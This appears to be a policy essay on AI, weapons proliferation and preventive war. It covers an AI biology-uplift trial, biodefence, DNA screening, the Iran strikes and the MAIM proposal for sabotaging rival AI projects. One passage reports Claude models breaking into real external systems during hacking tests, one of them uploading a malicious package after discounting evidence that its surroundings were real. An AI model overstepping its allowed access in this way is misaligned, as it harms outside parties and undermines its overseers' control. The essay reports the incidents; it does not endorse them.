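Researchers can test whether AI makes laboratory biology easier for beginners. In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a laboratory. The tasks used a harmless virus to model the work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half the participants could use the internet. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Nobody taught either group the techniques or told them which materials to choose.

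Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). People with AI succeeded more often at growing cells (69% compared with 55%) and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.6.

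Specialists and superforecasters had expected 12% of participants to succeed without AI and 27% with it, a much bigger effect than the trial found. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of finishing the core tasks. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not turn beginners into virologists, but only weak evidence that they didn't help at all.

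The result is surprising because leading models were already outscoring experts on written biology tests. In the laboratory, the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences or materials, and Hong and colleagues think beginners may have known too little to notice the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because people learn to handle cells more easily by watching than by reading.

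A real attacker would have a harder job in some ways than the participants, who had a stocked laboratory and never had to combine the tasks into one project. But an attacker could also use better models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic applies two thresholds to its models. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind.

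Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic had put Mythos 5 in the same category in June, calling this "a much less clear judgment" than for its earlier models. It put Opus 5 there in July. The CB-1 decisions are precautions, because the company says it is hard to be fully confident that a model has crossed that line. They therefore do not conflict with a trial in which most participants were undergraduates and hardly anyone finished.

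Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a virology test that includes images, where experts averaged 0.22. But experts who tried to plan catastrophic attacks with it found clear limits. It kept returning to the same designs, made over-optimistic plans and guessed at important figures, and it usually took a knowledgeable user to catch the mistakes. The biologists' median rating of its help was 2 out of 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. No expert has yet rated any Anthropic model as equal to a world-leading specialist.

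*Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's page for the model that followed in November, says the company gives access only to vetted organisations because the model is so capable in biology and cybersecurity. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic decided that this model had not reached CB-2 either. He agreed, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in capability. These are all a company's judgements about its own products, and much of the evidence is necessarily secret.

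### States with experts, and North Korea

A government's scientists can already grow cells and follow a protocol, so they mainly need help with designing something new. Suppose a project has four stages, all of which must succeed. Beginners with a 50% chance at each stage would succeed 6% of the time, and an AI that raised one stage to 90% would lift this only to 11%. A state's team might have a 95% chance at each of three stages but only a 10% chance at the fourth, the design stage. It would succeed about 9% of the time, or 43% if AI raised its chance at the design stage to 50%.

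The numbers are invented, but they show how the same AI could be nearly useless to beginners and very valuable to experts. Hong and colleagues make the related point that trained researchers can ask better questions and recognise bad answers. Anthropic also thought Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, even though it judged the model below CB-2.

North Korea may be a state of this kind. The US State Department's 2023 report on compliance with arms control treaties, which Aschenbrenner quotes, says it has a "dedicated, national level offensive program". North Korea joined the biological weapons convention in 1987, so the programme would be illegal. The public version of the report leaves out the intelligence behind this assessment, which could overstate or understate the programme. American agencies wrongly concluded in 2002 that Iraq had biological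 weapons, and Western governments failed to grasp the size of the Soviet programme until one of its scientists defected in 1989.

AI might supply the skill in genetic engineering that North Korea's scientists seem to lack. The country built nuclear weapons and long-range missiles under heavy sanctions, so it can organise difficult technical work. A trial with students in Massachusetts cannot show how much AI would help a state weapons programme. A trial with experienced virologists would be a better test, but it would be hard to run responsibly, and its results would be hard to publish. The filters on commercial chatbots would not stop a government that had stolen the model weights.

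### Defences against disease

AI can also make up for missing expertise on the defending side. In an exercise that Anthropic describes, five biologists, each paired with a specialist in using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered fungus that attacks rice. Two of the teams included experts on plant disease. The graders could not reliably tell those teams' plans from the others, and the best team of generalists beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the AI model.

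This is encouraging for defenders, but AI that lets generalists do specialists' work would presumably help attackers too. The exercise also produced only a plan, and farmers would still have needed resistant rice, which takes seasons to breed, test and grow.

#### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA can screen orders by comparing each one with the sequences of dangerous organisms and checking the customer's identity. This could stop an attack before it starts, but it works best against threats already on a list. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported that AI could redesign the genes for known toxins so that screening software missed many of them. Updated software then caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. In Anthropic's test of whether a model could get around screening, Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens, and the company doubts that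 success in this test means the DNA would work.

Software that predicts what a DNA sequence does, instead of matching it against known threats, could in principle detect a weapon nobody has seen before. But screening protects the public only if nearly every DNA supplier does it, and it does little to stop a state that makes its own DNA.

#### Finding an outbreak early

An outbreak that starts with $I_0$ infected people and doubles every $d$ days reaches

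$$I(t) = I_0 \times 2^{t/d}$$

infections after $t$ days. If 100 people are infected at first and the number doubles every three days, there are about 100,000 infections after 30 days and 3.3 million after 45. Detecting the outbreak 15 days sooner therefore means facing a thirty-second of the infections.

Hospitals notice a disease only after people fall ill, which is too late for the pathogens Aschenbrenner fears, which spread silently. Laboratories can instead sequence all the genetic material in sewage and look for anything growing exponentially, even if nobody predicted the pathogen. AI could help pick out unfamiliar sequences, but somebody must already be collecting enough samples in the right places, and detection only helps if officials act on it.

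#### Vaccines and treatments

Vaccine design is already fast. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within about two days of getting the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but regulators did not authorise it until December. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved only those two days. AI could save much more time by predicting which vaccines will fail, running factories or shortening trials, though regulators would have to trust its predictions before they skipped any tests on people.

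Since the COVID-19 pandemic, governments and vaccine makers have aimed to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Even in that time, an unchecked outbreak that doubled every three days would double 33 times, more than enough to infect everyone on Earth. Other measures would have to slow the disease until a vaccine was ready.

Most vaccines work against only one virus or a few close relatives, so an attacker with a thousand viruses would overwhelm vaccine factories. Nobody has yet found the universal defence against viruses that Aschenbrenner thinks possible. Manufacturers still update flu vaccines regularly, and a defence against all viruses would not protect people from bacteria or toxins.

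#### Clean air and protective equipment

A good filter removes particles from the air whatever organism they carry. If each infected person would normally infect $R_0$ others, and two independent measures block shares $a$ and $b$ of transmission, each person infects

$$R = R_0(1-a)(1-b)$$

others. An outbreak shrinks when $R$ is below 1. With an $R_0$ of 3, two measures that each block half of transmission bring $R$ down to 0.75. For a disease as contagious as measles, with an $R_0$ of perhaps 15, the measures together would have to block more than 93%.

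Ventilation, filters and masks help against airborne disease. Far-ultraviolet lamps may help too, as they kill airborne microbes at a wavelength that barely penetrates human skin. The lamps have performed well in test rooms, but there is little evidence yet on how many infections they prevent in ordinary buildings. None of this equipment stops a disease that spreads through food, water or insects.

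Reusable respirators are the quickest defence to deploy because a government can store them in advance. At $30 each, buying one for each of 50 million workers who keep food, power and hospitals running would cost $1.5 billion, less than 1% of the Pentagon's cost estimate for Golden Dome. The workers could start wearing them on the day an outbreak was detected, even if the pathogen was still unknown.

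### Defences against drones

Soldiers in Ukraine jam drones, shoot them, catch them in nets and ram them with other drones. Attackers adapt to each method. For example, drones that trail an optical fibre have no radio link to jam, and drones that steer themselves may not need one. Microwave weapons, which damage electronics directly, should work against many kinds of drone, though mostly at short range and less well against shielded ones.

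Defending against drones is sometimes cheaper than attacking with them. Ukraine shoots down some of Russia's long-range drones with interceptors that cost a few thousand dollars each, much less than the drones do. AI could make interceptors more accurate and assign them to targets faster. Even so, if an attacker sent a million tiny drones at a city and the defence stopped 99.9% of them, 1,000 would get through.

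The difficulty of defending against drones therefore depends heavily on the target. Concrete shelters and mesh could protect bombers and missile launchers from most small drones, which would help preserve second-strike capability. Insect-sized drones would struggle to enter a sealed building with filtered air, so some protection against pathogens would also help against these drones. But people have to go outside, and no country could shield everyone all the time.

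### Would the balance settle?

Aschenbrenner told Patel that if the world got through the volatile years around superintelligence, the balance between attack and defence would become stable, even though new weapons of mass destruction had appeared. Nuclear weapons are a poor precedent for this, because nobody has found a defence that could stop a large attack. Whatever stability exists comes from the threat of retaliation and from governments' control of uranium and plutonium. Neither would reliably stop a small group with a cheap pathogen, so biological weapons would require an actual defence, and nuclear history does not show that one is possible.

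Speed could make this harder. Suppose a new weapon takes two years to design and six months to make, while the defence takes two years to design and three years to deploy. If both sides start together, the weapon is ready 2.5 years before the defence. Now suppose AI makes design instant for both. The weapon is ready in six months and the defence in three years, so the gap is still 2.5 years. But faster research would also produce new weapons more often. The average number of weapons without a defence is

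$$U = \lambda G$$

where $\lambda$ is the number of new weapons a year and $G$ the gap in years. With one new weapon every five years, $U$ is 0.5. With two a year, it is 5. Better design tools for the defence would hardly help, because nearly all the delay is in deployment.

Defences that work against a whole class of weapons avoid this problem. A building with clean air has some protection against an airborne pathogen that nobody has invented yet, so $G$ can be close to zero. Faster deployment would also help, and robots might eventually build and install equipment much more quickly than people can. But in Aschenbrenner's account, superintelligence arrives before the robots, which would leave a dangerous period between the two.

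A stable balance between attack and defence seems more likely for drones than for pathogens. An attacker has to build every drone it uses, so both sides need factories and the richer one has an advantage. A pathogen copies itself, so an attacker needs only enough to start an outbreak, while the defender has to protect billions of people. Nobody can say whether a general defence against unforeseen weapons would exist.

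Governments could start on the general defences now, because filters, respirators and sewage sequencing do not require superintelligence. So far they have shown little urgency. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 projects, together worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the type Moderna had designed in two days.

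## Could a leading state stop others from acquiring such weapons?

Because defences against new weapons would take years to deploy, a state with superintelligence would presumably also try to stop the weapons from spreading. It could guard the AI that might design them, search for secret programmes, reward governments for not developing them, or destroy what other governments had built.

How hard this would be depends on whom the leading state wants to restrain. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) aim non-proliferation at "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. They expect the superpowers to restrain one another by threatening sabotage. Aschenbrenner's regime, led by the United States and its allies, would also restrain rival powers such as Russia. China and Russia might help to enforce the narrower plan, since neither wants terrorists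 to have engineered pathogens. They would have good reason to help others evade Aschenbrenner's plan, because it would target them.

Even the narrower plan could meet resistance, because great powers protect their smaller partners. In October 2026 Russia and China tried to block a UN Security Council meeting about Iran's breach of its nuclear obligations, according to Boston 25 News' *Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear facilities damaged in US strikes* (2026).

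### Guarding the weights and the chips

Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to protect model weights as they protect other dangerous secrets, and to track advanced chips as they track uranium.

The size of a model's weights makes them slower to steal. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A thief sending data out of the building at one gigabit per second would need about four and a half hours to copy it. If the company capped outgoing traffic at 10 megabits per second, the theft would take more than 18 days, long enough that somebody might notice. Anthropic began limiting outgoing traffic in 2025. But a cap does not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk drive, or a researcher from remembering the main ideas behind a training method.

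*America's Superintelligence Project*, by the consultancy Gladstone AI, describes much worse security than this. People inside the leading American labs told Gladstone's investigators, who finished their first study in early 2024, that foreign states were regularly stealing model weights. The sources are anonymous, so outsiders cannot check this claim. By April 2025 Gladstone thought most labs had improved their security, though not enough to keep China out. It also warns that many of the necessary measures take months or years to put in place, which is a problem for any government that waits for superintelligence before acting.

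Anyone can download an open-weight model, because its developer has published the weights, and can then remove its safeguards. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the leading closed models by some months. If the lag is six months, a dangerous ability that appears in a closed model in January will probably be available to everyone by July. That is enough time to fix a lot of software, but far too little to install air-cleaning equipment in a country's buildings. American security measures cannot lengthen the lag much if Chinese companies can develop the same ability on their own and choose to publish the weights.

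Chips are easier to control because few companies can make the best ones. Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced American chips had been able to rent them in data centres abroad, and on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to close this large gap. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that will give companies from restricted countries more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The 22 restricted countries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence, and that officials will judge applications case by case.

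A cluster of 100,000 chips is more than 130 times the 750-chip threshold, so the rule should make it hard for a restricted company to train a frontier model abroad. It would do less to stop somebody from running an existing model. If each copy needed eight chips, 750 chips could run more than 90 copies day and night, which might be plenty for a team working on a pathogen.

Smugglers can get around the controls too. Mint's *Nvidia chip row* describes the alleged smuggling of $2.5 billion of Nvidia-powered servers to China. At roughly $40,000 per chip, that would be about 60,000 chips, or 80 times the new threshold.

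The US government is also approving sales to China of some of the technology it says it wants to withhold. The head of the export control bureau pressed his staff to approve sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. On the day of the new rule, Trump said selling less advanced chips was "a good thing, not a bad thing", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. Like Aschenbrenner's list, the list of restricted countries groups China and Russia with Iran and North Korea. But the sales suggest that officials want to keep China behind rather than stop it.

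### Searching for secret programmes

Nuclear programmes are unusually easy to detect because they need large buildings, much specialised equipment and uranium. But satellite pictures may not show what is inside a site. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared six years of images of Iran's Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near the Natanz enrichment plant. It found more road activity there in 2026 than ever before, along with work to strengthen the entrances and to flatten and remove excavated rock. But its analysts could neither confirm nor refute a reported Israeli claim that Iran had moved centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, into the complex, according to CP24's *Surge in construction at suspected Iran nuclear site* (2026).

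Iran said in 2020 that the complex would house a factory for assembling centrifuges. In *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso think the halls are also big enough for an enrichment plant, and that older tunnels next door may hold enriched uranium. All three uses would look much the same from above. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, objected that satellite images could not settle the matter and called for inspectors to visit, but CSIS noted that his government was keeping them out.

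The uranium itself is almost impossible to see. At the last count, Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. As a solid compound, it would take up roughly 130 litres, less than many bathtubs hold. Iran has to keep it in separate containers to prevent a chain reaction, but a few ordinary vehicles could still move it.

AI can search far more images than people can. Suppose a country has 10,000 tunnels and large buildings, two of which are secret enrichment plants. An AI that recognised 90% of such plants and wrongly flagged 1% of other sites would list about 102 sites, nearly all of them false alarms. Suppose it also checked trade records for suspicious purchases, and this test caught 80% of real plants and wrongly flagged 5% of other sites. If the two tests' errors were unrelated, keeping only the sites flagged by both would shrink the list to six or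 seven, but the chance that it included both plants would be about 52%.

A list of seven suspected sites is very useful if inspectors can visit them to weigh uranium, check seals and take dust samples that show how enriched the uranium is. Without inspectors, a government must decide whether to bomb all seven sites when five probably have nothing to do with weapons.

The other side can distort the results of both tests. Front companies can buy parts that have ordinary uses, and a state that stockpiled parts years ago may not need to buy any. CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program* raises the possibility that some of the activity around the damaged tunnels at Isfahan was staged for satellites to see. Satellite images can also become unavailable. Lair, Hosford and colleagues' *Iranian Missile Production Infrastructure After Epic Fury* notes that a hold on commercial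 images of the Middle East during the 2026 war, including those from Planet Labs, left independent analysts with much less to examine.

A biological weapons laboratory would be harder to find than any of this, because it can look exactly like a vaccine laboratory. Superintelligence might notice faint patterns in purchases, hiring or messages, but a small team could leave very few. Human informants would remain valuable. The US State Department was offering $20 million for information in November 2026 even for a programme as conspicuous as Iran's.

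### Paying others to hold back

Aschenbrenner's offer, a share of the benefits in return for restraint, would have to be worth more to a government than its own programme. In the simplest terms it accepts if

$$qB > V$$

where $B$ is the value of what the leader promises, $q$ the chance that the leader keeps delivering it, and $V$ the value of the programme it would give up. If $B$ is 100 and $V$ is 60, $q$ must be above 60%. Superintelligence would raise $B$, because the leader could offer new medicines and cheap energy. But it might lower $q$, because a leader that was pulling further ahead every month would have less and less need to keep its promises.

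Iran accepted such a bargain in 2015. It limited enrichment to 3.67%, sent nearly all its enriched uranium to Russia and gave inspectors much more access than the usual rules require. In return, other countries lifted sanctions. Trump withdrew in 2018 although inspectors had found Iran in compliance, and his withdrawal freed Iran to make highly enriched uranium and better centrifuges (Bunn 2026, *Managing the Dangers of Iran's Remaining Nuclear Capabilities*). Iran produced the 440.9 kg after that.

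Libya's experience makes disarmament look riskier. The country gave up its nuclear programme in 2003 for better relations with the West, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korean officials have cited this as a reason to keep their own weapons.

The form of the benefits matters too. Under Atoms for Peace, countries received reactors, and some used them to make plutonium. A leader in AI could avoid repeating this by keeping the model on its own servers and letting others send it questions, refusing dangerous requests and cutting off anyone who cheated. But few governments would want their hospitals and power stations to depend on a service that a foreign rival could switch off. The leader could instead hand over finished products, such as the recipe for a vaccine. Recipients could count on keeping these, but the leader would then have less to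 withhold if a recipient restarted its weapons programme.

### Sabotage and war against Iran

Stuxnet, a computer program that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, was a mild use of force. It changed the machines' speed while showing their operators normal readings, and probably wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Iran replaced the damaged machines and had about 19,000 centrifuges installed by late 2013.

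Albright and colleagues attribute the next attacks to Israel. In July 2020 an explosion destroyed a centrifuge assembly plant at Natanz, and in June 2021 a drone hit a factory at Karaj that made centrifuge parts. Iran repaired the Karaj factory and announced it would put the replacement for the Natanz plant inside Pickaxe Mountain. The sabotage delayed Iran but also pushed part of its programme deep into granite, where even the heaviest American non-nuclear bombs would have difficulty destroying it.

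Israel began bombing openly on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. The attacks caused immense damage, but they left the outside world knowing less about the most dangerous material:

| Part of the programme | Damage | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges | Nearly 22,000 out of action | How many more Iran had built but not installed |
| 60% enriched uranium | No confirmed loss | Where the 440.9 kg is |
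| Plant making uranium gas for centrifuges | Destroyed | Whether Iran has equipment elsewhere |
| Isfahan tunnels | Entrances hit | Damage inside, and whether a new enrichment plant is there |
| Weapon-building sites | Several badly damaged | Whether later clean-up was for rebuilding or to hide evidence |
| Pickaxe Mountain | No visible attack in 2025 | What Iran has put inside |

The centrifuge figure comes from Albright's think tank, the Institute for Science and International Security, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). Arab News' *Iran nuclear program ‘set back’ but not wiped out* reports that an analyst at the institute believes at least 220 kg of the uranium is in the Isfahan tunnels and the rest is under rubble at Fordow.

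Destroying so many centrifuges matters less than it seems while that uranium is missing. By the standard measure of enrichment effort, a country that has reached 60% has done about 99% of the work needed to reach weapons grade, which is 90%. A few hundred advanced centrifuges in a hidden hall could finish enough for one bomb within weeks. Someone would still have to turn that uranium into a working weapon, and the attacks may have done more lasting harm to Iran's ability to do this. The Institute concluded in May 2026 that the attacks had crippled Iran's weapon-building work and killed important people (Vilches Arguello, 2026, *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows*).

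Estimates of how long the strikes delayed Iran's nuclear programme vary widely. An early US military intelligence report put the delay at "maybe a few months", according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*, and the Pentagon later said up to two years. Middle East Eye's *US intel says war on Iran has not set back Iran's nuclear* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that US intelligence agencies thought Iran would have needed three to six months to build a bomb before the June strikes, and nine months to a year afterwards. These figures partly measure different things, since making a single bomb from the surviving uranium might take a year, while rebuilding the whole industry would take much longer. Ephraim Asculai, a former Israeli atomic energy official, thinks the damage may buy only two or three years, because Iran still has the knowledge, the staff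 and most of the equipment (Israel National News' *The threat from Isfahan*).

The second and much larger war, which began on 28 February 2026, had not changed the US estimate by May, because most of the attacks hit Iran's conventional forces, government and industry. In October Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA, said his agency had seen no attempt to repair the bombed nuclear sites. The attacks may have persuaded Iran to stop, or Iran may be working in secret. It may also never have decided to build a bomb, in which case its not having one is little evidence of whether the strikes worked.

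The attacks also ended the inspections that could have settled this. Before June 2025, IAEA inspectors were in Iranian facilities almost every day. By November 2026 they could not account for the 440.9 kg or for 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Iran argues that it does not have to accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*, recounts that on 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing began. They have never seen the plant and do not know exactly where it is.

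#### What better AI would have changed

Better AI would have helped most before the bombing. It might have tracked the vehicles that served the uranium stores, linked them to intercepted messages and purchases, and given planners a good guess at where the uranium containers were. It might also have found more ways into Iranian computers than Stuxnet's designers did. But the attackers already knew where Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan were. They lacked a way to see through rock and a conventional bomb that could reach the deepest halls. Superintelligence might eventually design tiny drones that could crawl through ventilation shafts, but someone would still have to build them and get them to the sites.

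AI would have had even less effect on Iran's willingness to try again. If a leading state can delay a programme but can't change the government's mind, it has to keep monitoring and attacking the programme.

### Tools that misbehave

A state with advanced AI might use the AI itself, rather than bombs, to disable weapons programmes. Gladstone AI wants an American superintelligence project to develop "AI-powered denial capabilities" that would let the United States "stabilize the geostrategic environment", which is very close to Aschenbrenner's prediction. The public version of its report blacks out what these capabilities would be, but says that one would be useless if it behaved unpredictably or followed its instructions in ways that caused serious side effects.

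AI companies soon reported examples. Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026 that Claude models had broken into real outside systems in four incidents during hacking tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. According to CNN and The Indian Express, Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

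Anthropic's incidents began with human mistakes, and better test procedures would have prevented them. The incidents are still a bad sign for automated sabotage, which depends on knowing which systems are real and which belong to the target. An AI sent to disable a weapons laboratory might follow a shared network into a hospital, or treat a live missile-warning system as a decoy.

Stuxnet spread to roughly 100,000 computers but harmed almost none of them, because it checked for a particular arrangement of industrial equipment before doing any damage. Its designers fixed its behaviour in advance and, according to The New York Times, tested it on centrifuges like Iran's. An AI agent that chose its own route would be more adaptable but much harder to test. If one operation in a thousand went seriously wrong, a campaign of 2,000 independent operations would have an 86% chance of at least one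 such failure.

### North Korea, and enforcement against a nuclear state

The United States tried most of these tools on North Korea before North Korea had a bomb. In 1994 the Clinton administration drew up plans to attack the reactor at Yongbyon, which could make plutonium. American commanders estimated that a war would kill or wound 52,000 US and 490,000 South Korean troops in its first three months. Clinton instead made a deal in which North Korea froze its plutonium programme under inspection, and the United States promised fuel oil and help in getting two power reactors.

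Both sides had grievances within a few years. The reactors fell far behind schedule, and in 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. The deal collapsed, and North Korea expelled the inspectors and tested its first bomb in 2006. In 2010 it showed a visiting American scientist, Siegfried Hecker, a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges at Yongbyon, one of the most closely watched places in the world. Satellite photographs of the building had not revealed what it was for.

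Detection has since improved, but it did not stop North Korea from expanding its nuclear site at Yongbyon. CSIS (2026) used satellite images to follow the construction of another building there from December 2024 until its completion in April 2026, and the IAEA believes it is a new enrichment plant. By then North Korea had about 60 warheads, and nobody was willing to bomb it.

Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not attack, even though China did not yet have a bomb, and China tested one in 1964. Today, Russia or China could respond to an open attack on a weapons laboratory by destroying American cities. Better intelligence would not reduce that danger unless the attacker could also prevent retaliation.

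Covert sabotage is less likely to start a war, partly because the victim can pretend not to have noticed, but it has to continue for as long as the victim keeps trying. Suppose each operation delays a programme by six months and carries an independent 2% chance of starting a war. Holding the programme back for three years would take six operations and carry an 11% risk of war. Over ten years the risk would be 33%. Aschenbrenner expects the volatile period to last only a few years, so he could accept that 11% risk and still think enforcement worthwhile. But if the other state has nuclear weapons, an 11% chance of war with it may be worse than the new weapon the sabotage was meant to prevent.

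## Would the race to superintelligence provoke a first strike?

States that fall behind in AI would have their own reason to use force. A rival that expected an American superintelligence to disarm it in two years would still have its nuclear weapons today, and might prefer to fight while it could. In a preventive attack like this, a state strikes because it expects to be in a worse position later and doubts that the other side would keep a promise of restraint, even if it does not believe the other side is about to strike. In 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, argued for fighting Russia sooner because he expected that within a few years it would be too strong to beat. Historians still dispute how much this fear contributed to the First World War.

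Let $W$ be what the weaker state expects to lose by waiting, $s$ the chance that an attack removes the danger, and $A$ the cost of attacking, including any retaliation. Attacking looks better than waiting when

$$sW > A$$

If $W$ is 60 and $s$ is 70%, an attack looks worthwhile if the harm to the attacker is less than 42. A government would have to guess all three numbers, so an exaggerated fear of a rival's progress could start a war as easily as real progress could.

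### Exposed data centres

Aschenbrenner told Patel that the danger would be greatest after the leader had built superintelligence but before it had robots and factories, when there would be "an enormous incentive for first strike". The superintelligence would then be software in a few enormous data centres. It could design decisive weapons, but nobody would have made them yet, so a rival might still stop it by destroying the data centres.

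Patel pointed out that a data centre would be an easy target. Countries can hide nuclear weapons in submarines or under mountains, but a data centre using 100 gigawatts, over a fifth of American electricity production, would be visible from space, and a cruise missile could hit it. He asked why China would not blow up a data centre in Arizona, or invade Taiwan, where the United States gets its chips. Aschenbrenner agreed that China might attack the data centre, perhaps in a way nobody could trace. He also wanted the United States to prepare something like Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iran's centrifuges, for use against a Chinese project.

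He thought the United States would probably have to protect its data centres by threatening nuclear retaliation, which he called "a terrible option". His precedent was West Berlin, which lay deep inside East Germany. Its small Western garrison could not have held off the Soviet army, so Eisenhower and Kennedy threatened nuclear war to protect the city.

A threat to defend Arizona is easier to believe than a threat to defend Berlin, because Arizona is American territory. But the Soviet Union could tolerate West Berlin as it was, especially after East Germany built the Wall in 1961 and stopped its citizens from leaving. A rival that left an American superintelligence alone might lose its nuclear deterrent. In the inequality above, a nuclear threat raises $A$, the rival's loss from attacking, but does not reduce $W$, its loss from waiting, which was small when the Berlin threats worked.

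Aschenbrenner particularly feared a close race. With a lead of only three months, he said, both sides would abandon caution, and new weapons could upset mutually assured destruction every few weeks. He preferred a lead of about two years, which would leave time to make the AI safe. To the rival, however, a long lead makes defeat look more certain. Aschenbrenner also thought superintelligence might win before the robots arrived, by manipulating enemy generals or finding a way to disable their nuclear weapons. A rival that took this possibility seriously could not safely wait until superintelligence existed, so it would have to attack earlier and on weaker evidence.

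### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the great powers should accept that their AI projects are vulnerable and use this to restrain one another. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They called the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. It would work roughly like this:

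1. A state starts a project that could give it sole control of superintelligence. The clearest sign would be an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems develop their successors without human help.
2. Rivals detect the project by watching its data centres and chip supplies and by spying on its researchers.
3. They warn the state to stop and make clear what they will do if it continues.
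4. If it continues, they begin with covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run.
5. If that fails, they move to open cyberattacks on the data centres or the power plants that supply them.
6. As a last resort they bomb the data centres, or threaten things that have nothing to do with AI.

If every government expects this response, none should think it worth starting such a project.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, explain that MAIM's name deliberately echoes MAD, but that under MAIM a state acts before a rival's project succeeds instead of retaliating after an attack. The threat therefore does not depend on surviving a first strike or on the victim knowing who was responsible. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison is not very reassuring, because MAIM depends on states being able to see one another's projects,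 and the bombing of Iran ended the inspections that had shown what Iran was doing.

In the podcast interview *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks said he expected sabotage over AI abilities that threaten a second strike, such as finding submarines and mobile launchers or designing a missile defence that works. He thought superpowers would have good reason to cooperate against AI that helps terrorists make pathogens. He also wanted states to build data centres away from cities, so that an attacker could cut off the centres' power without blacking out a city, which he thought would make bombing "pretty needless". He said he was describing where the world might go, not claiming that China already thought this way.

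### Objections to mutual sabotage

The trigger for a first strike is hard to define. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, points out that a missile launch is unmistakable but AI research has no equivalent moment. If AI did 40% of a laboratory's research one year, 60% the next and 80% the year after, it would be unclear when China should attack. *Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that rivals would have to react by about the time AI research is fully automated. If superintelligence followed within weeks, they would have no time to escalate their sabotage step by step.

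Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put this last stage at months to years. They also argue that a vague threat can deter. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. The argument is reasonable for power grids, because a hacker who shuts one down knows that it is an attack, but a company that automates slightly more of its research each month may not realise that it has gone far enough to provoke a response.

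Sabotage might also fail to stop a project. Developers save copies of a model during training, so if a run is spoiled they may lose only the work done since the last good copy. According to MIRI's essay, even Stuxnet probably damaged only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. The essay also describes two tabletop exercises on superintelligence in which American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other without halting either side. Wildeford and Delaney expect that a determined state could spread its computing across many sites, put some of it underground and rebuild what it lost.

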